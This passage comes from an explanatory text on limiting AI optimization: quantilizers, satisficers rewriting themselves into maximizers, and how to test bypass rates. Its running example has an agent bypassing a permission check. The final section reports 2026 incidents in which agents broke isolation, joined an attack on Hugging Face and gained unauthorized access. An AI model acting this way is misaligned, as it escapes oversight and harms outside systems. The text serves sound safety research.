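When one choice affects the next, small changes can also lead an agent to outcomes the baseline hardly ever reaches. Suppose the transfer account starts with several hundred permissions, and every night the operator adds one or removes one with equal probability. An agent adds one with probability 0.6, so no choice is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was for the operator. After 100 nights, the chance that the account has gained at least 40 permissions is about one in 25,000 for the operator and one in 40 for the agent. The agent's chance is over 600 times higher.

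This problem also appeared in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, and they prove that it is general. Almost no penalty on an agent's individual actions can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward. In their pandemic simulation, where the agent sets lockdown rules and the score omits the political cost, the baseline had a true reward of −12.26. The best penalty on actions raised this only to −12.20, while the best penalty on the situations the agent reached raised it to −10.24. The difference was much smaller in traffic control, where penalizing actions already gave most of the improvement.

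*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes *quantilal control*, a method that builds such a limit into quantilizing. It applies to an agent that moves among a finite number of known states. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). Both add up over time, with later steps discounted. The designers assume only that the baseline policy σ has an average penalty of at most 1. A weight η converts the penalty into units of reward. One natural choice for η is the average amount by which the score overrates what the baseline achieves.

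Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in state s. The agent prepares for the worst penalty consistent with the assumption, which is one concentrated in a single state. The penalty there can be as high as 1/Z_σ(s) before the baseline's average exceeds 1. The agent's expected penalty is then Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s), and the worst state is the one where this ratio is largest. So the agent chooses the policy that maximizes

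average reward − η × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

If nights are independent and each plan counts as a state, this formula has the same form as the earlier bound E_Q[U] − k/q. The difference matters for the agent that collects permissions, because the formula penalizes it for spending time with far more permissions than the operator would ever accumulate, even though its individual choices look ordinary.

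Kosoy proves that with ordinary discounting, the best policy can choose based on the current state alone. It may need to randomize, though, which an ordinary maximizer never needs to do.

The policy is also practical to compute, at least when the list of states is short. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, and a number t. The shares must be consistent with how the environment moves between states, and the agent's time in each state can be at most t times the baseline's. The agent maximizes its average reward minus ηt. The constraints and the objective are linear, so this is a standard linear program and can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Kosoy first showed this for approximate solutions and then for exact ones.

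However, the input has to describe every state, and a network with 100 accounts, each either locked or unlocked, has about 10³⁰ states. Kosoy left two cases for later work: environments that the agent doesn't know in advance, and environments that it can only partly observe.

Quantilal control also assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm done at each step, an assumption Taylor used the trading AI example to discredit. Designers can work around this by including the record of past trades in the state. The baseline then almost never reaches a state with a file containing a hostile program, so the formula penalizes that state heavily. But if the state has to include the whole past, the number of states becomes enormous, and the designers are again quantilizing whole histories. To avoid this, they have to decide which parts of the past could matter.

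### Handing the job to a maximizer

An agent can also escape its own limit by changing its code or giving the work to another program. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that satisficers will tend to do this. In general,

E[U, if some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if that agent only satisfices U]

because the maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds where others punish agents for being maximizers. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold therefore has another option, which is to turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. If rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

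A transfer agent with a threshold of 0.95 could replace its planner with one that always picks the highest-scoring plan. The new planner would bypass the check every night and score 0.995, so the replacement is acceptable. Nothing so far makes the agent prefer the replacement, since complying is also acceptable. One commenter asks why a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold wouldn't stay as it is, which seems a fair objection to the title of Armstrong's post.

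Another commenter describes a case where the satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because they meet her target. Her expected prize as a satisficer is therefore

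½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, and her expected prize would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Before the coin toss, becoming a maximizer is the only choice that meets her target.

The transfer agent could be in the same position. Suppose every plan scores 0.91 on half the nights because of heavy traffic. On the other nights, the compliant plan scores 0.97 and the bypass scores 0.995. An agent that would comply on those quieter nights has an expected score of 0.94, which is below its threshold of 0.95. If it turns itself into a maximizer, its expected score rises to 0.9525, which is above the threshold.

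Commenters reply that Sally's problem comes from making decisions one at a time. An *updateless* agent chooses a whole strategy in advance and then follows it. An updateless Sally would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepts this, but points out that she would behave like a maximizer anyway. She would still differ from a maximizer in games where several strategies meet her target, because she would choose among them by her original rule.

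A more basic objection concerns what "satisficer" means. Sally's target applies to her expected number of paperclips. We could instead give her a utility that stops rising at 9 paperclips and have her maximize expected utility. She would then value 9 and 10 equally, expect 8.5 either way, and have no reason to change. The two definitions also differ on long shots. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it meets a target of 9 expected paperclips. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 would rather have 9 paperclips for certain.

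Armstrong answers that the second kind of agent is already a maximizer, but with a ceiling on its utility. It has the pink-car problem and will keep looking for ways to make its 9 paperclips slightly more certain. Armstrong and the objector agree about how both agents behave and disagree only about which one deserves the name. Neither definition offers much reassurance for the permission check.

Armstrong also tried to design a satisficer that cares about staying above its threshold in the future. But such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall if it never learns anything new.

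Taking away the agent's access to its own code doesn't solve the problem, because it can still build another system. One commenter worries about helpers that keep gathering resources for a satisficer after it has what it needs. Arbital adds that an agent's reasoning contains many steps where taking the best option is as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficing planner that sorts plans by score and takes the first has already taken the best option.

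### Approving your own design is not enough

Yudkowsky distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent of the same design. According to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable with respect to a property if it will build *only* successors that share that property. A satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it would consider either another satisficer or a maximizer good enough.

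An agent can be stable and still be unsafe. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips has a stable goal, because it would build only successors that also want paperclips. Designers want the properties that protect them to be stable, such as the limit on how often the agent bypasses the check.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) introduced the framework, which models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile. Their agents had to prove that a successor's actions would meet some criterion, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, obstructs this when the successor relies on the same kind of proof.

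In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid this obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that only an agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. In a fair world, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could do just as well by pretending to rewire itself and then acting as the rewired robot would have. So an updateless maximizer that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For an agent that considers each action separately, the result also requires that the agent's decisions don't undermine one another. The three call this second result unsatisfying because it more or less assumes that the agent is right to trust itself.

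The argument for whole policies also applies to an updateless satisficer. If a policy that involves self-modification meets the threshold, so does the policy that imitates it, so the agent never *needs* to modify itself. But the satisficer may still modify itself or imitate a maximizer, and either would undermine the permission check.

Arbital's *Other-izing* says that finding a rule that is both stable and realistic for an agent with limited computing power is an open problem. It rejects satisficing partly because it allows waste. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 and a plan worth 0.98 could mix in a small chance of a plan worth nothing and still meet its threshold. It also considers a *meliorizer*, which keeps its current policy until it finds a better one. A meliorizer would approve of another meliorizer, but it might also see becoming a maximizer as an improvement.

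How much of this matters for language models is less clear. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) treats it as an open question whether an AI's alignment must be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work to it. But the transfer agent can cause trouble without reflecting on its own design, just by installing a program that picks the fastest route.

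### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

According to Arbital, the key idea in quantilizing is that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer or to build a more powerful optimizer. This is because the cap applies to these actions too. If the operator would build a maximizer with probability b, a quantilizer will build one with probability at most b/q.

Suppose that on one night in ten million, the operator would install a route optimizer that bypasses the check every night. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 installs it on at most one night in 100,000. This is ten times rarer than a direct bypass, which lasts only one night, but the optimizer keeps running once installed. The table shows how many nights out of 10,000 the optimizer would run on average, if it scores at least as well as every compliant plan and nobody removes it.

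| Operator's chance of installing it each night | Nights it runs under the operator | Nights it runs under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1 in ten million | 5 | 484 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 484 | 9,001 |
| 1 in 50 | 9,951 | 10,000 |

The quantilizer bypasses the check directly about once in the same period, so in the second row the optimizer does several hundred times as much damage as the agent's own bypasses. The guarantee about harm still holds, since 484 is less than 100 times 5. But designers have badly underestimated the baseline's harm if they measured only how often the operator bypasses the check, and not how often the operator installs programs that would bypass it.

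In the last row, the guarantee provides no protection. One night in 50 is 2 percent, which is more than the 1 percent that the quantilizer draws from, so the agent installs the optimizer almost immediately. This row may well be the realistic one, because people routinely install schedulers, solvers and thermostats to save work, and a careful operator could easily install a scheduler without noticing that it ignores the permission check.

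Designers can reduce the damage by restoring the server from a clean copy every morning, so anything the agent installs lasts only one night. At the operator's rate of one in ten million, the expected number of nights falls from 484 to 0.1. This works only if the optimizer hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

A chain of quantilizers can also undo the cap, much as resetting the anchor undoes a divergence budget. If each quantilizer uses the same q but takes its predecessor's behaviour as its baseline, the first bypasses the check on one night in 10,000, the second on one in 100, and the third every night. Arbital suggests that building an equally mild agent could count as a mild action. A quantilizer's successor is equally mild only if it keeps the original baseline and the two rounds of selection together stay within the original cap.

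### Targets with an upper limit

Armstrong returned to the problem in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) with agents that have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A satisficer can always become a maximizer because more expected utility never takes it below its threshold. If the agent must also stay below an upper limit, a maximizer may overshoot it. With a target range of 0.985 to 0.992, the transfer agent can't hand the job to a program that scores 0.995.

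Suppose an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. It has to plan for three possible pairs, which gives eight deterministic policies. Always choosing the higher-valued action averages 25/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. The only deterministic policies that work are cyclic. For instance, the agent can choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. No maximizer has cyclic preferences, whatever its utility function, so the agent can't reach its target by becoming one.

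A companion post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, calls such an agent a *doubly bounded satisficer*. Here the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and choose one as its utility. If its target is close to 1/2, it can choose at random. If the target is close to 2/3, it has to take the higher number nearly every time, so an upper limit doesn't always rule out maximizing. For targets in between it can use odd mixtures, such as taking the higher number when both are above 1/2 and choosing at random otherwise. Armstrong gives the average for this policy as 19/48, which seems to be a slip. When both numbers are above 1/2, the higher one averages 5/6, so the correct figure is

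¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48

The example works equally well with a target of 25/48.

A doubly bounded agent whose estimate is already inside the target range may also have a reason to avoid new evidence, since it could move the estimate out. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and therefore refuses to watch a video that would show whether the claim is true. A transfer agent of this kind might prefer not to read the access logs for the same reason.

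These agents aren't stable in Yudkowsky's sense either. Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to turn itself into something else very quickly, though usually not a maximizer. He also concedes that the agent can mix an extreme policy with a wasteful one. *Aspiration-based* designs, which also aim for a set expectation instead of the highest one, have the same loophole. The transfer agent could use it by installing the route optimizer and switching it off one night in a hundred.

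## Test whether the limit holds in experiments and deployed systems

A test of an agent's limit should vary how much the agent gains by bypassing the permission check, while holding fixed how often the trusted operator would bypass it. If both change at once, testers can't tell which one affected the agent's behavior. In a test copy of the transfer system, they can vary the gain by making the bypass faster or slower.

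The designs should respond differently. In the table, the best compliant plan scores 0.990 and the operator bypasses the check once in a million nights. The epsilon-optimal agent has a tolerance of 0.004 on its average score, the quantilizer has q = 0.01, and the imitation-anchored policy has a penalty weight β of 0.002.

| Gain | Exact maximizer | Epsilon-optimal agent | Quantilizer | Imitation-anchored policy |
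|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | Never | 0 to 80% of nights | Never | 1 night in 610,000 |
| 0.000001 | Every night | 0 to 100% | 1 night in 10,000 | 1 night in 50,000 |
| 0.005 | Every night | 20 to 100% | 1 night in 10,000 | 1 night in 4,100 |
| 0.010 | Every night | 60 to 100% | 1 night in 10,000 | 1 night in 340 |

The exact maximizer switches from never bypassing the check to always bypassing it as the gain passes zero. The epsilon-optimal agent may bypass it at any rate when the gain is small, but once the gain passes 0.004 it must do so on some nights to stay within its tolerance. The quantilizer's bypass rate reaches its cap as soon as the bypass becomes the best-scoring plan, and a larger gain doesn't raise it. The imitation-anchored policy's rate rises without a jump, doubling with every extra 0.0014 of gain.

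An agent that complies at every gain up to 0.004 could be a quantilizer or an epsilon-optimal agent whose selection rule happens to favour compliance. Testers need to try gains above the tolerance to tell them apart.

They can also hold the gain at 0.005 and change the baseline to a careless operator who bypasses the check one night in 1,000. The quantilizer's rate should then rise to 10 percent and the anchored policy's to about 20 percent. The exact maximizer's rate stays at 100 percent because it doesn't use the baseline.

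### How many trials a test needs

As with the operator's record, if testers see no bypass in n trials, they can be 95 percent confident only that the agent's bypass rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a bypass at each gain they test. If they see one bypass, they need about 47,000 trials in total at that gain.

A correctly built quantilizer with a cap of one in 10,000 would usually fail this test. It would average about three bypasses of the check in 30,000 trials, with only a 5 percent chance of none. Designers who want to demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 should therefore set the cap well below that. With q = 0.1, the cap is one in 100,000, and the agent would pass about 74 percent of the time.

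Some questions need far fewer trials. At a gain of 0.010, a thousand trials have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bypass by the anchored policy, compared with about 10 percent for the quantilizer. With the careless operator as the baseline, a thousand trials should produce about 100 bypasses, which is enough to check that the agent makes the bypass about 100 times likelier rather than 200 times. This tests only the multiplier, so the designers still have to find out how often the real operator bypasses the check.

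### Carey's three tasks

Published experiments on quantilizers are much smaller than this, and they measure average performance instead of how often a rare action occurs. Carey used three simulated tasks, each with a score that differs from what the designers want.

| Task | Human recordings | Score given to the agent | What the designers want | What an agent trained on the score did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
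| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the agent's score, kept the top fraction q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01) and trained a neural network to imitate them. An imitator learned from all the recordings, and an optimizer learned by trial and error to maximize the score.

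In all three tasks, the optimizer got a high score but performed badly by the designers' true measure, and the quantilizers did better by that measure. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. The other Hopper quantilizers did about as well as the imitator, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because trapping the ball can make the true score lower than the in-game score but never higher. Carey therefore expected quantilizing to work best there, but it worked best in Hopper, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

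Part of the explanation is that the guarantee only limits how bad the worst case can be, so a task can still go well without it. In Hopper, the recordings with the most forward lean were also better runs by the true measure, so ranking by lean selected better examples to imitate. Lean was a terrible guide for an optimizer that could go beyond the range of what people did, though it was useful within that range.

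The trained agents were also only rough quantilizers. A smaller q should produce a higher score, as it did in Mountain Car and Hopper, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball. Imitating the best games didn't reliably produce an agent that scored well, so the experiment was a weak test of the guarantee.

In Hopper, the cap did not hold for individual movements. The people who made the recordings could only push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all. The trained agent used the average of the movements its networks predicted, which might be a third of a full push. None of those people could have made that movement, so its baseline probability was zero. The theory therefore doesn't cover the most successful quantilizer in the experiment.

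These results are encouraging evidence that quantilizing can help avoid gross failures, but they can't show that a cap holds for rare actions. Carey trained each agent only five times and compared averages, and an action taken once in 10,000 attempts would hardly have changed those averages.

### A grid with one faulty tile

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the permission check. An agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles and can stay on any of them. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9 a step, and most other tiles are worth 0.1. A faulty tile gives the agent a reward of 1 but has a true value of 0. An agent that prefers the faulty tile to a goal therefore gains 0.1 a step by its own score and does 1.0 in hidden harm.

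The experiment compared three kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the expected total reward after each action, and took a random action 10 percent of the time. The second was a Boltzmann-rational (softmax) agent. The third explored the whole grid, picked a random tile from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stayed on it.

Everitt and colleagues call the third agent a quantilizer. In the terms used here, it is a satisficer with a random selection rule, because it has a threshold but no trusted baseline. If it picks evenly among the goals and the faulty tile, its average true reward should be 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The table gives the true reward each agent earned, averaged over 100 runs of a million steps.

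| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Random errors barely helped the first two agents. With two or four goals, the third did about as well as it would have by choosing evenly. With one goal and a threshold of 0.8, it did far worse, which Everitt and colleagues don't explain. Its true reward of 0.05 means that it settled on the faulty tile in about 95 runs out of 100, instead of the 50 expected from an even choice, so it can't have been choosing evenly.

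The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. The agent picks one tile and stays there permanently, so with four goals, about one run in five should earn almost nothing and the rest should earn about 0.9. A company that installed one such agent on each of its servers would lose about a fifth of its servers completely.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most 0.1 percent of the states are faulty and the threshold is well chosen, this agent's long-run average reward is within about 0.06 of the best possible. But the proof assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay wherever it chooses, which they admit is rarely true outside toy problems. The permission check falls far short of a condition like the first. Good plans would have to outnumber faulty ones, but a network with a hundred unchecked accounts has far more ways around the check than through it.

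They also show by example why the agent should choose among destinations rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and many others lead to the same faulty state, which appears to be worth exactly 1. An agent that errs at random among actions will nearly always end up in the faulty state, while one that picks at random between the two states will end up there only half the time. For the transfer agent, this would mean counting all the unchecked accounts as a single way around the check, but someone has to recognize that they belong together.

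### Agents that learn to hit a target

Aspiration-based agents aim for a set amount of reward instead of maximizing it, and they have proved hard to train. In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) adapted Q-learning to train such agents, working under Jobst Heitzig of the SatisfIA project.

In the simplest version, the agent randomizes among its actions so that the expected reward is always a fixed fraction λ of the way from its worst action to its best. When the agent only had to choose repeatedly among slot-machine arms, its total reward rose in proportion to λ, but in a simulated boat race it rose roughly with the square of λ. Dumas gives a small example in which the total is 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 gets a quarter of the maximum. Designers therefore can't tell from λ alone how much total reward the agent will get.

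Another version starts with a target for the total reward. If the agent simply subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, a lucky reward can push the total past the target. In one of Dumas's examples, the target is 10, but half the time the agent gets 15 before it can prevent this. The other half it gets exactly 10, so it averages 12.5. Aspiration rescaling instead adjusts the target at each step so that it stays achievable. Dumas proves that this method meets the original target on average if the agent's estimates are right.

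In the experiments, the estimates were inaccurate and the simple subtraction was more stable. Early in training, the agent underestimated how much reward it could get, and a correction for this made it choose its highest-scoring actions at first, whatever its target was. Later in training, it learned to offset the excess by avoiding reward towards the end of each attempt. This brings the average back to the target, but a transfer agent that worked this way might bypass the check early in the year and sit idle at the end.

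An aspiration-based agent needs accurate estimates of its options' scores, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank the options correctly. Suppose the transfer agent has a target of 0.990 and underestimates every plan's score by 0.005. It will estimate the compliant plan at 0.985 and the bypass at 0.990, so it will bypass the check every night. The same error would not change an exact maximizer's behavior.

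Dumas also tried training upper and lower limits on the reward first, then steering between them. In the slot-machine and boat-race tasks, the agents settled on their behaviour within 100,000 steps but still underestimated the rewards. After a million steps, rescaling worked about as well as simple subtraction. Rescaling still performed poorly in a third task, where the agent had to cross an empty room. Dumas suspects that the two limits were learned from such different experience, one mostly from standing in a corner and the other from heading for the exit, that they gave little guidance for anything in between.

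Dumas concludes that the method isn't yet stable enough to replace ordinary maximization. These tests measured only whether the agent hit its target, and none included a hidden harm, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether hitting the target keeps an agent away from harmful plans.

### Best-of-n sampling in language models

There is more evidence on best-of-n sampling because developers already use it. This method caps each answer's probability at n times its baseline probability. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows.

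Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain this as a *winner's curse*. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, a reward model has often overrated the answer it scores highest out of many. The researchers prove that under fairly general conditions, the average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of answers, n, grows, so it can't rise and fall repeatedly. This makes the best n easier to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for it using examples with both a proxy score and a true one. In their experiments, it avoided most of the decline with little extra computation.

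Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson* sampling, which draws the number of samples at random. If the average number is μ + 1, no answer can become more than μ + 1 times as likely as it is under the baseline. They show that the method comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible KL divergence for the same average score. They first convert every score into a rank, so a bypass that comes first by 0.005 gets the same rank as one that comes first by 0.000001, and the size of the gain has no effect. An imitation-anchored policy that minimizes KL divergence using raw scores becomes more likely to bypass the check as the gain grows. If it were trained on ranks, it would also have a cap that doesn't depend on the gain.

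When the score is unreliable, the best n can be small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about as often as real annotators disagree. Performance fell once n passed 16. At n = 16, the transfer agent would bypass the check at most once in 62,500 nights.

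Other work tries to improve the score or penalize departures from the baseline. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work showed that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Its method instead makes the selection more pessimistic, using a single reward model that needs no retraining.

All these experiments vary how hard the agent selects and measure the average quality of its answers. The n with the best average could still be too high for the permission check, because an action taken once in 62,500 attempts hardly changes the average even if it does enormous harm. The experiments also don't vary the gain from one identifiable action while keeping its baseline probability fixed.

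The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to that in one respect, because it changed only the prompt and counted how often models broke a rule. But the models could finish those tasks only by breaking the rule, so the gain from breaking it was always large. Testers could add a way to finish the task within the rule that works 99, 90 or 50 percent of the time, and change nothing else. The baseline would be how often an imitation model breaks the rule on the same tasks.

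### What the incidents of 2026 can show

Real agents are far from perfect maximizers, but they still circumvent restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around limits on data access, with minimal real-world effects. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, covers a much more serious case. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

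These incidents show that imperfection alone does not keep agents within their restrictions, but they provide very little evidence about agents' tolerance or how agents respond to a small gain. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. No compliant plan could succeed, so the gain from cheating was probably close to the largest possible. An exact maximizer would have cheated, and so would an epsilon-optimal agent with any ordinary tolerance. An agent that complies whenever the gain is small might also have cheated.

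The agents also misjudged the gain. METR found that they had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how the answers were obtained. Much of what they did next was meant to defeat this nonexistent check. An agent acts on its own estimate of the gain, so testers who set the real gain at 0.005 also need to find out what the agent believes it is.

Incident counts don't give a reliable rate either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. The ratio of one case per 120 million transcripts means little, because an automatic first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them. All four cases also came from evaluations in which Claude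 had been told it was in a simulation but had a live connection by mistake.

The same problem affects routine monitoring. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its completions. If only one completion in a hundred gave the model a restriction to circumvent and a reason to do so, the rate in those cases could be as high as 1 percent, even though the overall rate appears to meet the one-in-10,000 standard.

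Investigators can learn more by replaying an incident with one detail changed. Anthropic did this with a transcript from one of its four cases, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The same method could test how the model responds to changes in what it gains by breaking a restriction. Investigators could edit the transcript to give a permitted approach a good chance of working, raise that chance in steps, and count how often the model still chooses the forbidden one.
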